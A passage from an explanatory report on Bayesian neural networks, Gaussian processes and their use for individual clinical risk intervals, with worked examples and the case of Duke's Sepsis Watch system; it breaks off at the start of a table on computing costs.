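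The average has to be taken over risks, not weights. Risk rises with age in both draw 1 and draw 3, but the weights u and v each have opposite signs in the two draws. A network with the average of these two draws' weights would give the 80-year-old a risk of 0.13, lower than in either draw, and its predicted risk would fall with age.

### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The posterior is hard to compute because p(D) is the integral of p(D | w) p(w) over every possible set of weights, and no formula exists for it. Approximating it by trying ten values of each weight would take 10,000 combinations for the network above, and 10¹⁰⁰ for a network with only 100 weights. The posterior also has many separate peaks. Every peak has copies, because swapping two hidden units along with all their weights changes no prediction. Other peaks correspond to networks that make different predictions.

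Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids p(D) by using only the slope of the log posterior, which does not depend on it. The method treats w as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior is high, and repeats four steps:

1. Give the particle a push in a random direction.
2. Simulate its slide over the surface in many small steps, computing the slope from all the patients at each step.
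3. Accept the end point as the next draw, or stay put, with a probability that corrects for the errors of the simulation.
4. Discard the early draws, which still depend on the starting point, and keep the rest.

A long enough run of Markov chain Monte Carlo visits sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability. This is the usual reference standard, but it is far too slow for routine use. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*) ran it on networks that classify small photographs and film reviews, and the run on photographs alone took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

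Even then, nobody can be sure that a run was long enough. Izmailov and colleagues compared how much each prediction varied within a run and across separate runs. The two amounts nearly matched for 91% of the predicted probabilities on the photographs and 98% on the reviews, although some individual weights differed greatly between runs. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the same draws on artificially corrupted photographs. The runs differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some types of corruption, so they were probably exploring different parts of the posterior.

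### Variational inference: a simpler distribution in place of the posterior

*Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimisation. Developers choose a family of simple distributions q(w) and search for the member closest to the posterior. They do this by maximising

$$E_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The first term is higher when weights drawn from q fit the data better. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. Maximising the first term minus the second is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from q to the true posterior, and it does not require p(D).

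The usual family, called *mean-field*, gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others:

$$q(w) = \prod_j N(w_j;\ \mu_j, \sigma_j^2).$$

Training adjusts the means μ and standard deviations σ of the weights. Drawing a set of weights then takes very little computation, because it only requires one random number per weight.

Mean-field inference has a reputation for understating uncertainty. The divergence heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so the fitted q ends up inside the posterior. Mean-field inference also cannot represent correlated errors in the weights. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that the effect on a prediction depends on the patient.

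Suppose a linear model uses systolic and diastolic blood pressure, which usually rise together. The data then determine the sum of the two weights well but say little about their difference. Let each weight have a posterior variance of 1, with a correlation of −0.9. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the variances of the predictions are as follows:

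| | Exact posterior | Independent normals |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 1 | 0.19 |
| Prediction, both pressures 1 unit above average | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Prediction, one pressure 1 unit above average and the other 1 unit below | 3.80 | 0.38 |

The approximation nearly doubles the variance for the common kind of patient but gives only a tenth of the correct variance for the unusual patient. Odgers and colleagues proved for linear regression that the approximation overstates the variance on average for patients like those in the training data, and that too much variance in some directions always accompanies too little in others. If the same holds for a clinical network, its intervals would be least trustworthy for patients with rare combinations of predictors, which is when doctors need them most.

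### Laplace, dropout and partly Bayesian networks

The *Laplace approximation* starts from a network that developers have already trained. It measures how sharply the log posterior curves around the trained weights ŵ and fits a normal distribution with that curvature. If H is the matrix of curvatures, the approximate posterior is N(ŵ, H⁻¹). The common linearised version also replaces the network with a straight-line approximation near ŵ. If J lists how much the patient's log-odds change with each weight, the variance of the log-odds is

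$$J\,H^{-1}J^{\top}.$$

For a logistic regression, J is the patient's predictor values and, with a flat prior, H⁻¹ is the matrix V from the shortcut formula, so the CRASH interval is a Laplace approximation. The approximation works well there because the log-likelihood has a single, nearly symmetrical peak. In a neural network, it describes one peak and leaves out the others, which tends to understate uncertainty. For large networks, developers often keep only the diagonal of H, which ignores correlated errors, as mean-field inference does. In the blood pressure example, both methods give 0.19.

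*Dropout* switches off a random share p of a network's hidden units at each training step to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely. Developers normally turn it off for prediction. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same patient's data through the network many times and treating the varying outputs as draws from an approximate posterior. This method, *Monte Carlo dropout*, is popular because it needs almost no change to an existing network.

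Simple algebra reveals its weakness. If dropout acts on the last hidden layer, and the remaining units are scaled up by 1/(1−p) to keep the average the same, the variance of the log-odds is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (v_j h_j)^2.$$

Suppose four units each contribute 0.5 to the log-odds. With the same fitted weights, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 0.5 if the dropout rate p is 0.2 and 1.0 if p is 0.5. This standard deviation does not depend on the number of patients, so more data does not by itself reduce it. Monte Carlo dropout can therefore understate or overstate uncertainty, depending on the dropout rate, which developers often choose for other reasons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) also lists this dependence as the method's main drawback.

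Another way to save computation is to make only some layers Bayesian and give the rest fixed weights. The spread of risks then leaves out uncertainty about the fixed weights, except where the Bayesian layers happen to compensate for it.

Izmailov and colleagues used their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws as the reference for checking several approximations on the photographs. They measured how often each method chose the same class as the reference, and the average distance between the two sets of probabilities (0 if identical, 1 if they do not overlap). The first row compares one reference run with the other two.

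| Method | Same class as reference | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, another run | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best sampler using small batches of data | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

A deep ensemble, which uses no prior and no explicit posterior, came closer to the Bayesian answer than the standard Bayesian approximation did. Both gave more confident predictions than the reference method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On these photographs both were also better calibrated than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whose predictions were not confident enough. A method can therefore be close to the exact posterior without being well calibrated, because the posterior depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

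### What a credible interval assumes

Doctors would find the prior the hardest assumption to check. In a logistic regression, the weight for age is the change in log-odds per decade, and a clinician can say which values are absurd. In the five draws above, u was positive four times and negative once, although the risk rose with age every time, so a clinician could not say which values of u are plausible. Developers therefore choose a prior for convenience, and its effect on the risks is easy to overlook. If the prior on the weights gives a patient's log-odds a standard deviation of 5, the model gives a 56% probability before training that the risk is below 0.05 or above 0.95, although few clinical outcomes are that predictable.

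How much the choice of prior matters is unclear. Izmailov and colleagues found that performance changed little across a wide range of prior variances and across three families of prior. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared four families (normal, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) on three image datasets with seven approximate methods. They found that the family made little difference but the method made a large difference. Both studies used tens of thousands of examples and judged average performance. Data from a few hundred patients would do less to correct a poor prior, and average performance can hide the prior's effect on one person's interval.

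The likelihood assumes that patients' outcomes are independent once their predictors are known, and that the outcomes are recorded correctly. Patients who share a hospital can break the first assumption, and a missed diagnosis breaks the second. The posterior is also conditional on the network's design and on the population in the data, so it leaves out most modelling-choice uncertainty and all applicability uncertainty. A more exact posterior does not help with applicability uncertainty. On the corrupted photographs, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 70.9% accurate, compared with 77.0% for the deep ensemble and 71.0% for a single ordinary network.

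### The dispute over cold posteriors

If the prior and likelihood were right and the computation exact, no other way of using the data should predict better on average. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that something did. They introduced a *temperature* T:

$$p_T(w\mid D) \propto \big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower T gives a *cold posterior*, which concentrates on the best-fitting weights. On the photographs, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, while temperatures below 0.1 gave clearly better results. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

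Cooling narrows individual intervals because it is equivalent to copying the data 1/T times and sharpening the prior to match. At T = 0.01, a study of 500 patients counts as 50,000. If the posterior is roughly normal, its standard deviation is multiplied by √T, which here is a tenth. A patient with a risk of 0.30 and an interval from 0.14 to 0.54 would then have an interval from 0.28 to 0.32, with no new data. The narrower interval is no longer a 95% credible interval under the stated prior and likelihood.

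Researchers have offered several explanations, which are not mutually exclusive:

- **Augmented data.** Developers often train on flipped and cropped copies of each image, which the likelihood does not account for. Izmailov and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they turned this off, and on the reviews T = 1 gave the best accuracy. Cheng and colleagues cite later work in which the effect persisted even after a more careful treatment of the copies.
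- **Curated labels.** *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) attributes the effect to the way people label benchmark data. If several labellers had to agree on an image, its one recorded label is worth several, and a cold posterior makes up for the missing ones. As the theory predicts, adding noise to the labels removed the effect and eventually reversed it.
- **A poor prior.** *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) shows that common priors on weights can imply much noisier outcomes than the data contain, and that cooling usually reduces this.
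- **A poor approximation.** Odgers and colleagues showed that cooling can help even when the prior and likelihood are right, because it corrects the excess variance that mean-field inference gives to typical cases.

The last explanation fits the newest evidence. Cheng and colleagues still found a strong effect without augmented data when they used mean-field inference, which performed worst even at its best temperature. The effect was weak for methods that train several networks together and push them to differ. Izmailov and colleagues, who came closest to the exact posterior, found almost none. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the approximation, though *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that nobody had fully explained it.

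Cooling is a risky way to correct clinical intervals. In the blood pressure example, a temperature of 0.53 would give the typical patient the right variance of 0.20. But the unusual patient's variance would also fall to 0.20, making it 19 times too small instead of ten times. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern: cold posteriors matched the exact predictions better for familiar data, and warm ones (T above 1) did so for unfamiliar data. It is also unclear how far the dispute over cooling applies to medicine. Recording death within 30 days needs no panel of labellers, but a diagnosis that three radiologists agreed on is similar to the labels of the curated images.

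### Better sampling since 2025

If much of the trouble comes from crude approximations, better sampling should help. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) first train several ordinary networks, so that sampling starts from weights that already fit well. From each network they run a sampler that moves through the possible weights at constant speed, changing only its direction. Using several starting points helps to cover separate peaks of the posterior distribution, and fixing the number of steps makes the run time predictable. The sampler omits the accept-or-reject step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This leaves a small bias, which they control by keeping the steps short.

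On six small regression datasets, the method assigned higher probability to the true outcomes than a deep ensemble did. It also scored slightly higher than the previous best sampler and took as little as a tenth of the time. The gain over the deep ensemble was smaller on a yes/no prediction task with census data, where accuracy was 85.1% compared with 84.6%. None of the datasets involved clinical risk, but many clinical models are about the same size as these networks.

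The 2025 sampler needs the whole dataset at every step. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) adapted it to use small random batches. Batches make the slope noisier for some weights than for others, and Sommer and colleagues proved that this uneven noise pulls the sampler away from the true posterior. Rescaling the weights to even out the noise removed most of this bias. With the same number of passes through the data, the batch version came close to the full version on two of three regression tasks and was somewhat worse on the third. A further version that adjusts its own step size worked on networks with up to 22 million weights, where it matched or beat most rival samplers. Some bias remains because computing the exact correction is impractical.

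### Two hundred networks for intensive care

The main early clinical study of these methods, by Dusenberry and colleagues, used recurrent networks to predict death in hospital from intensive-care records. These networks process a patient's drugs, laboratory results and notes day by day. The records came from MIMIC-III, which covers 46,520 patients at a Boston hospital, of whom 9,974 died, and eICU, which covers over 200,000 admissions across the United States.

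On MIMIC-III they trained 200 networks that differed only in the random seed. The test AUROC averaged 0.862 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and calibration was good, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one network to another. Yet the predicted probability of death for a single patient varied by as much as 57.5 percentage points across the networks.

Dusenberry and colleagues then turned the risks into decisions by giving each network its own threshold, set so that it flagged 70% of the patients who died. Nearly all the networks made the same decision for some patients, but they were deeply divided on others. Whether a doctor received a warning about one of these patients would have depended on the random seed. The seed could also favour one sex over the other, as networks that performed better for men tended to perform worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44 across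 the 200 networks.

These spreads come from a deep ensemble, so they leave out the uncertainty from a limited sample of patients. The Bayesian networks in the study used mean-field variational inference, with 200 draws of the weights per patient. Dusenberry and colleagues made different parts of the network Bayesian, including the *embeddings*, which are the lists of numbers that represent each word, drug or test. The table gives the test results. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened), so lower is better.

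| Uncertain weights | MIMIC-III AUROC | MIMIC-III log loss | eICU AUROC | eICU log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ensemble of 200) | 0.864 | 0.205 | 0.787 | 0.244 |
| Embeddings only | 0.861 | 0.206 | 0.773 | 0.162 |
| Output layer only | 0.857 | 0.225 | 0.758 | 0.181 |
| Hidden and output layers | 0.861 | 0.210 | 0.782 | 0.171 |
| Recurrent, hidden and output layers | 0.854 | 0.215 | 0.781 | 0.158 |
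| All | 0.855 | 0.210 | 0.782 | 0.154 |

Dusenberry and colleagues conclude that every Bayesian version matched or beat the ensemble on log loss. On MIMIC-III, however, the ensemble had the lowest log loss, and only the version with Bayesian embeddings came close. On the eICU test data the ensemble looks far worse than the Bayesian versions, with a log loss of 0.244. This is hard to explain, because its log loss on the validation data was 0.144, second only to the fully Bayesian network. The versions also differed in size, not just in which layers were Bayesian. The search for the best settings chose recurrent layers of 16 units for the two versions with Bayesian recurrent layers and 1,024 units for all the others.

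The argument for Bayesian embeddings is that a single network could replace an ensemble of networks. For four patients, its risk distributions resembled those of the ensemble, but this was a comparison by eye, and the ensemble's distributions are not necessarily correct. The embeddings also help explain where the uncertainty comes from, because each word has its own distribution. Common words such as "the" had narrow distributions, while words that occurred only a few hundred times, such as "labwork", had wide ones. A patient whose notes contain many rare words could therefore have a wider interval, and a developer could trace it to those words.

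### Newer clinical uses

Larose, Archambault and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-task Bayesian model combining FDG-PET/CT imaging and clinical data*, built a Bayesian neural network for men with high-grade prostate cancer. It uses clinical data and scans from before surgery to predict whether the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, and to predict five later events such as recurrence and death from the cancer. They chose variational inference over Monte Carlo dropout, citing evidence that dropout gives unreliable uncertainty estimates and poor calibration.

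The study had only 295 patients, so its size is more typical of clinical datasets than that of the intensive-care work. The Bayesian network performed about as well as an otherwise identical ordinary one, though it was significantly worse on one measure for recurrence. Two established scores that use only clinical data, one of them based on more than 10,000 patients, predicted death from prostate cancer better than the Bayesian network, and Larose and colleagues kept one of the two for that outcome. The similar performance of the two networks shows that adding a risk distribution reduces performance little, but not that the distribution has the right width, which with 295 patients depends heavily on the prior and the approximation.

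Such studies do not all estimate the same kind of uncertainty. *Modeling the Uncertainty in Electronic Health Records* (2019) used a Bayesian network to estimate the uncertainty due to noise in the data, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to doubt about a patient's risk. Lechuga López and colleagues survey more recent work, including a 2024 model by Hess and colleagues that follows patients over time and separates uncertainty about the outcome from uncertainty about the model, and a 2025 system by Deng and colleagues that combines a form of dropout with deep ensembles on health records. In early 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no publicised use of Bayesian neural networks in industry. Five years later, Lechuga López and colleagues still found that few methods for quantifying uncertainty had reached clinical practice.

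## How does a Gaussian process give a distribution of risks?

In a Gaussian process, the developer puts the prior on the predictions themselves, by specifying how closely the predictions for two patients should agree given how similar the patients are. A clinician can judge whether such a prior is sensible, unlike a prior on a neural network's weights. For example, two women aged 62 and 63 with the same blood pressure should have nearly the same risk, while the risk of a 25-year-old man is a poor guide to either woman's.

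### Similar patients, similar predictions

The mathematics is exact when the outcome is a quantity, such as a change in blood pressure. Let f(x) be the average outcome of patients with predictors x. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over the whole function f. For any list of patients, the values of f have a joint normal distribution. Developers usually subtract the average outcome from the data and set the mean of f to zero. The covariance between two patients comes from a function called the *kernel*, and a common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

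$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The variance s² controls how far f typically is from its mean, and the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation between two patients' values of f falls as the distance between the patients grows. If both are 1, the correlation is 0.61 for patients one unit apart and 0.01 for patients three units apart.

Each observed outcome y is f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of development patients, and let k\* be the list of kernel values between the new patient x\* and each of them. Bayes' rule then gives the new patient's f a normal posterior with

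$$\text{mean} = k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the development patients' outcomes. The variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on how closely the new patient resembles the development patients.

Suppose the data contain one patient, at x = 0 with outcome y = 1, and let s² = ℓ = 1 and σ² = 0.1. For a new patient at x = 1, the kernel value is 0.61, so the mean is 0.61/1.1 = 0.55 and the variance is 1 − 0.61²/1.1 = 0.67.

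| New patient at | Kernel value | Mean of f | Variance of f | 95% interval for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.32 to 1.50 |
| x = 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 | −1.05 to 2.15 |
| x = 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.98 | −1.82 to 2.07 |
| x = 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.95 to 1.97 |

The interval widens with distance from the data, and by x = 3 the prediction has returned to the prior. A regression line instead extends its trend to patients unlike any in the data.

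The variance formula does not include the outcomes. Adding a second development patient at x = 2 lowers the variance at x = 1 from 0.67 to 0.40, whether that patient's outcome is 1 or −1. If it is −1, the two patients' outcomes conflict and the mean is 0, but the interval is as wide as when they agree. Conflicting outcomes can widen the interval only by leading the developer to choose a different kernel or a larger noise variance.

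### From a score to a risk

For a yes/no outcome, as Li, Rao and colleagues note in *Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records* (2021), developers can wrap a logistic function around f. The value f(x) becomes a *latent score*, the patient's log-odds, which converts to a risk r as in logistic regression. The posterior over the development patients' scores is then

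$$p(f\mid y) \propto N(f;\,0,K)\,\prod_i r_i^{y_i}(1-r_i)^{1-y_i}.$$

The product of a normal distribution and these yes/no terms is not normal, so the exact formulas no longer apply. Developers usually use the Laplace approximation or variational inference, as they do for Bayesian neural networks, but apply them to the patients' scores instead of a network's weights.

With one development patient, the Laplace approximation can be checked against numerical integration. If the prior variance is 1 and the outcome is "yes", the approximation gives that patient's score a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.81, compared with exact values of 0.41 and 0.83. The error is small here, but it can grow when outcomes are rare and the posterior is skewed.

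A numerical outcome reduced the variance at x = 0 from 1 to 0.09, but a yes/no outcome reduces it much less. For a patient whose risk is r, one yes/no outcome gives about as much information as a measurement of the log-odds with noise variance 1/(r(1−r)), which is 4 at a risk of 0.5 and 21 at a risk of 0.05. A Gaussian process therefore needs many similar patients to estimate a low risk precisely on the log-odds scale.

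Suppose the approximation gives a new patient a latent score with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% interval for the score runs from −2.57 to 0.57. Converting the mean and the ends of the interval to risks gives a central risk of 0.27 and an interval from about 0.07 to 0.64. The average risk is a little higher, at 0.29. Epistemic uncertainty accounts for 0.023 of the outcome's total variance of 0.207, or 11%, compared with about 1% for the head-injury patient in the CRASH example.

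Far from the data, the score returns to its prior mean. A prior mean of zero corresponds to a risk of 0.5, which is far too high for an outcome like death in the GUSTO-I trial, where 7% of patients died. A developer could set the prior mean to the log-odds of 7%, which is −2.59. With s² = 1, a patient unlike anyone in the data would then get a risk of 0.07 and an interval from 0.01 to 0.35. The width of that interval comes entirely from s². Its centre can also mislead, since a patient with an unprecedentedly low blood pressure would get the average patient's risk when any doctor would expect a higher one.

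### What the kernel assumes

In a Gaussian process, the kernel is the assumption that makes narrow risk intervals possible. Developers choose its form and then usually set its *hyperparameters* (here s², ℓ and σ²) by maximising the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed outcomes averaged over all the functions in the prior. For numerical outcomes from n patients, with Kₙ = K + σ²I, its logarithm is

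$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\, y^{\top}K_n^{-1}y \;-\; \tfrac12\log|K_n| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term is higher when the outcomes fit the kernel's pattern of similarity. The second penalises kernels so flexible that they could fit almost any outcomes. Take two development patients at x = 0 and x = 1, a new patient at x = 2, and the same s² and σ² as before:

| Length scale ℓ | Variance for the new patient | Log marginal likelihood, outcomes 1 and 1 | Log marginal likelihood, outcomes 1 and −1 |
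|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | −2.74 | −2.96 |
| 1 | 0.61 | −2.34 | −3.78 |
| 3 | 0.19 | −1.75 | −7.75 |

When the two neighbours agree, the longest length scale fits the data best, and when they disagree, the shortest does. Even when they agree, however, the data are only about 2.7 times as likely under a length scale of 3 as under 0.5, while the choice between them changes the new patient's variance fivefold. Developers commonly keep the best value and treat it as known, so the interval omits the uncertainty about the length scale. They can instead average over plausible hyperparameters, which takes more computation. Thousands of patients are often enough to determine the length scale, but a few hundred with a rare outcome may not be.

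The form of the kernel also matters. A single length scale for age implies that risk changes about equally fast at every age. In the CRASH data, age affected risk only after about 40. A long length scale would smooth out the change near 40, while a short one would make predictions for younger patients more uncertain than necessary.

Other kernels connect Gaussian processes to methods already described. If the kernel is the product xx′ plus a constant, f is a straight line and the Gaussian process is a Bayesian logistic regression. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer and independent priors approaches a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows. The prior on the weights therefore implies a kernel, although developers of such networks seldom examine that kernel.

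Similarity is harder to define when there are many predictors. The usual kernel gives each predictor j its own length scale:

$$k(x,x') = s^2\exp\left(-\tfrac12\sum_j \frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\right).$$

The length scales determine how differences in one predictor compare with differences in another, for example how many years of age count as much as a pupil that does not react to light. Suppose the predictors are independent, normally distributed and scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and every length scale is 1. The average kernel value between two random patients is 0.58 with one predictor, 0.06 with five and 0.004 with ten. With 20 it is about 0.00002, so hardly any patient resembles any other and every interval is close to the prior's. Longer length scales only partly help. If ℓ is the square root of the number of predictors, then with many predictors almost every pair has a kernel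 value near 0.37, and the kernel barely distinguishes close matches from distant ones. Correlation between real predictors reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Distance also depends only on the predictors in the model. A patient with a rare disease that the model does not include may have an ordinary age, blood pressure and heart rate. The model then gives that patient a narrow interval, because the predictor values are in the middle of the data. A patient from a hospital that measures blood pressure differently can get a narrow interval for the same reason, so the intervals mostly leave out applicability uncertainty here as well.

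### Inducing points and deep kernels

The exact formulas require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every development patient, which takes time proportional to the cube of their number. Li and colleagues had 788,880 patients for predicting heart failure alone, so their matrix would have had over 600 billion entries. *Sparse* Gaussian processes summarise the data with a much smaller set of *inducing points*, which are artificial patients whose predictor values the training procedure chooses. If K_uu holds the kernel values among the inducing points and K_uf those between inducing points and real patients, the approximation replaces K with

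$$Q = K_{uf}^{\top}K_{uu}^{-1}K_{uf}.$$

A popular version places the inducing points by maximising the marginal likelihood formula with Q in place of K, minus a penalty of t/(2σ²). Here t is the sum of the diagonal entries of K − Q, which is the total prior variance that the inducing points fail to capture. Suppose the real patients are at x = 0, 1 and 3. One inducing point at 0 captures all of the first patient's variance, about a third of the second's and almost none of the third's, so t is 1.63. Moving the point to 0.5 reduces t to 1.44, and adding another at 3 reduces it to 0.43.

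If developers use too few inducing points, a new patient may resemble hundreds of real patients but none of the inducing points. The approximation then gives that patient nearly the prior's wide interval, even though there are plenty of data on similar patients. Li and colleagues also warn that performance depends heavily on the inducing points and kernel parameters.

*Deep kernel learning* deals with the problem of many predictors by letting a neural network g, with weights w, supply the features on which the kernel compares patients:

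$$k\big(g(x,w),\,g(x',w)\big).$$

The network turns a long record into a short list of numbers, and training adjusts w together with the kernel's hyperparameters. This suits medical histories, because a sensible distance between two histories is hard to define by hand. BEHRT, one network that Li and colleagues describe, treats diagnoses and drugs as words, a visit as a sentence and the patient's whole history as a document.

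Because w is a single set of estimated weights, the Gaussian process represents uncertainty about how risk depends on the features, but none about the features themselves. If the network gives a patient with a rare condition the same features as a common type of patient, the distance between them is zero. In the one-patient example, the variance would be 0.09 when it should be close to 1. A network with very many weights can also overfit, because the marginal likelihood protects well against overfitting only when there are few hyperparameters. Li and colleagues therefore make the network Bayesian too, using variational inference for its weights.

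### Filling the gaps in a hospital record

At Duke University, Futoma, Hariharan and Heller applied a Gaussian process to the predictors and used a neural network to predict the risk, in *Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier* (2017). They wanted to predict sepsis, a life-threatening overreaction of the body to infection, because treatment is more effective when it starts early. Nurses check vital signs often, but laboratories run many tests only when a doctor orders them. In the 49,312 admissions they used, some tests, such as ammonia, were available for only 2% to 4% of patients. A recurrent neural network, however, needs a value for every variable at every hour.

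Their *multi-output* Gaussian process treats each of 34 vital signs and laboratory values as a function of time. The covariance between variable m at time t and variable m′ at time t′ is

$$\mathrm{cov}\big(f_m(t), f_{m'}(t')\big) = K^{M}_{mm'}\; e^{-|t-t'|/\ell}.$$

The matrix K^M describes how the variables are related, and the exponential makes the correlation between measurements weaken as the time between them grows. This kernel suits noisy physiological data because it allows rougher curves than the squared-exponential kernel. Each variable also has its own noise variance. The posterior formulas are the same as before, with measurements in place of patients.

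Take an invented patient and two variables, heart rate and blood lactate, which rises in severe infection. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.6, the length scale is 12 hours and the noise variance is 0.1. The Gaussian process gives these estimates of the patient's lactate now:

| Measurements available | Mean lactate now | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
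| Heart rate now, 2 units above average | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| Lactate six hours ago, 2 units above average | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1.65 | 0.50 |

The Gaussian process can therefore estimate lactate even for a patient who has not had it measured, with a variance that reflects how indirect the evidence is. To predict sepsis, Futoma and colleagues draw whole sets of hourly values from this posterior, feed each set into the recurrent network along with the patient's background and medications, and average the resulting risks.

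As with patients A and B earlier, the average doesn't show the spread of risks, which here would help a doctor decide whom to test. Suppose the network gives a risk of 0.70 in the half of the draws where lactate is high and 0.10 in the other half. The score is the average, 0.40, but a lactate test would move it to 0.70 or 0.10. A patient with complete test results could also score 0.40, but would have no missing results for a test to fill in.

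Even if Duke had displayed that spread, it would not have been a full risk interval. It covers uncertainty about the patient's current condition but not estimation uncertainty, because every draw goes through the same network with the same weights. The spread might also be inaccurate for the missing values. Futoma and colleagues trained the Gaussian process and the network together to predict sepsis, so nothing in the training forces the distribution for lactate to match the results a test would give. The kernel also ignores why doctors order tests. They tend to order a lactate test when they are worried, so patients without one are probably healthier than the estimates imply.

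Feeding the draws into the network gave modestly better predictions than feeding in only the posterior means. Compared with a network that carried the last measured value forward, the full method improved the AUROC by 4.3%. Four hours ahead, with a threshold that caught 85% of cases, it raised about 0.5 false alarms for every true one. This test was easy because the patients without sepsis contributed data up to discharge, when most of them were stable. For a fairer comparison, Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation*, matched each sepsis case to four similar admissions and made the prediction at the same relative point in each stay. On this harder test, the original method raised 2.2 false alarms per true alarm four hours ahead, with a threshold that caught 80% of cases.

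The improved version had 1.4, compared with 3.2 for NEWS, the general early-warning score the hospital had used before. It let the mean of each variable respond to drugs, with a jump after every dose that fades over time. It also summed three kernels with different length scales, because some variables change faster than others. The network also received a list of the tests staff had carried out in each hour, which captures some of the information in a doctor's decision to order a test. Futoma and colleagues listed uncertainty in the network's weights as future work.

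In *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) then tested the combined model on held-out admissions. Its C statistic for sepsis within four hours was 0.88, against 0.85 for the best of three simpler statistical models. At three alarms an hour, it caught only slightly more of the hospital's 17.9 daily cases than a random forest did (10.5 against 10.1). Bedoya and colleagues report bootstrap confidence intervals for the C statistics but not for individual patients' risks.

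### What clinicians at Duke see

Duke put its system, Sepsis Watch, into use in the emergency department on 5 November 2018. According to Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the first version ran the recurrent network without the Gaussian process, the part of the model that represented uncertainty. They explain that this simplified the engineering with "minimal reduction in performance", which the team judged by how well the model predicted sepsis. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested the system on 205,005 emergency visits in Ohio and, in *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, describe it as a recurrent neural network. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites.

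Clinicians at Duke do not appear to see an interval. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a display that gives each patient a coloured card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high and black for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. A nurse on the rapid response team reviews the records of patients with red and black cards and phones the emergency physician. Neither Sandhu and colleagues nor Sendak and colleagues mention an interval in the display, but both accounts date from 2020 and the display may have changed since.

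The Duke team also designed a one-page label for clinicians, based on the information that comes with medicines, and used a sepsis model as the example. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) lists the label's main sections, which include a summary, how the model calculates its score, its performance, directions for use and warnings. None of them is devoted to the uncertainty of an individual patient's score.

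Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. The nurses were uncomfortable assessing high-risk patients whose records contained little information, and they often waited for more results before phoning the physician. The cards didn't help with this, because a red card based on a full set of blood tests looked the same as one based on a few vital signs, even though the Gaussian process in the original model measured that difference.

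## What does each method cost to build and to run in a clinic?

Duke's team left the Gaussian process out of the first version of Sepsis Watch to simplify the engineering. Such practical demands help determine whether clinicians ever see an uncertainty interval. Developers need computing resources to train the model, and a hospital needs them for each prediction. Developers also have to give the hospital more than the model's fitted weights, because the weights alone aren't enough to compute an interval.

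In the table, n is the number of development patients, B the number of bootstrap models, K the number of networks in an ensemble, S the number of draws and M the number of inducing points. A *pass* is one run of a patient's data through a network.

| Method | Training | Prediction for one patient | What the hospital must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
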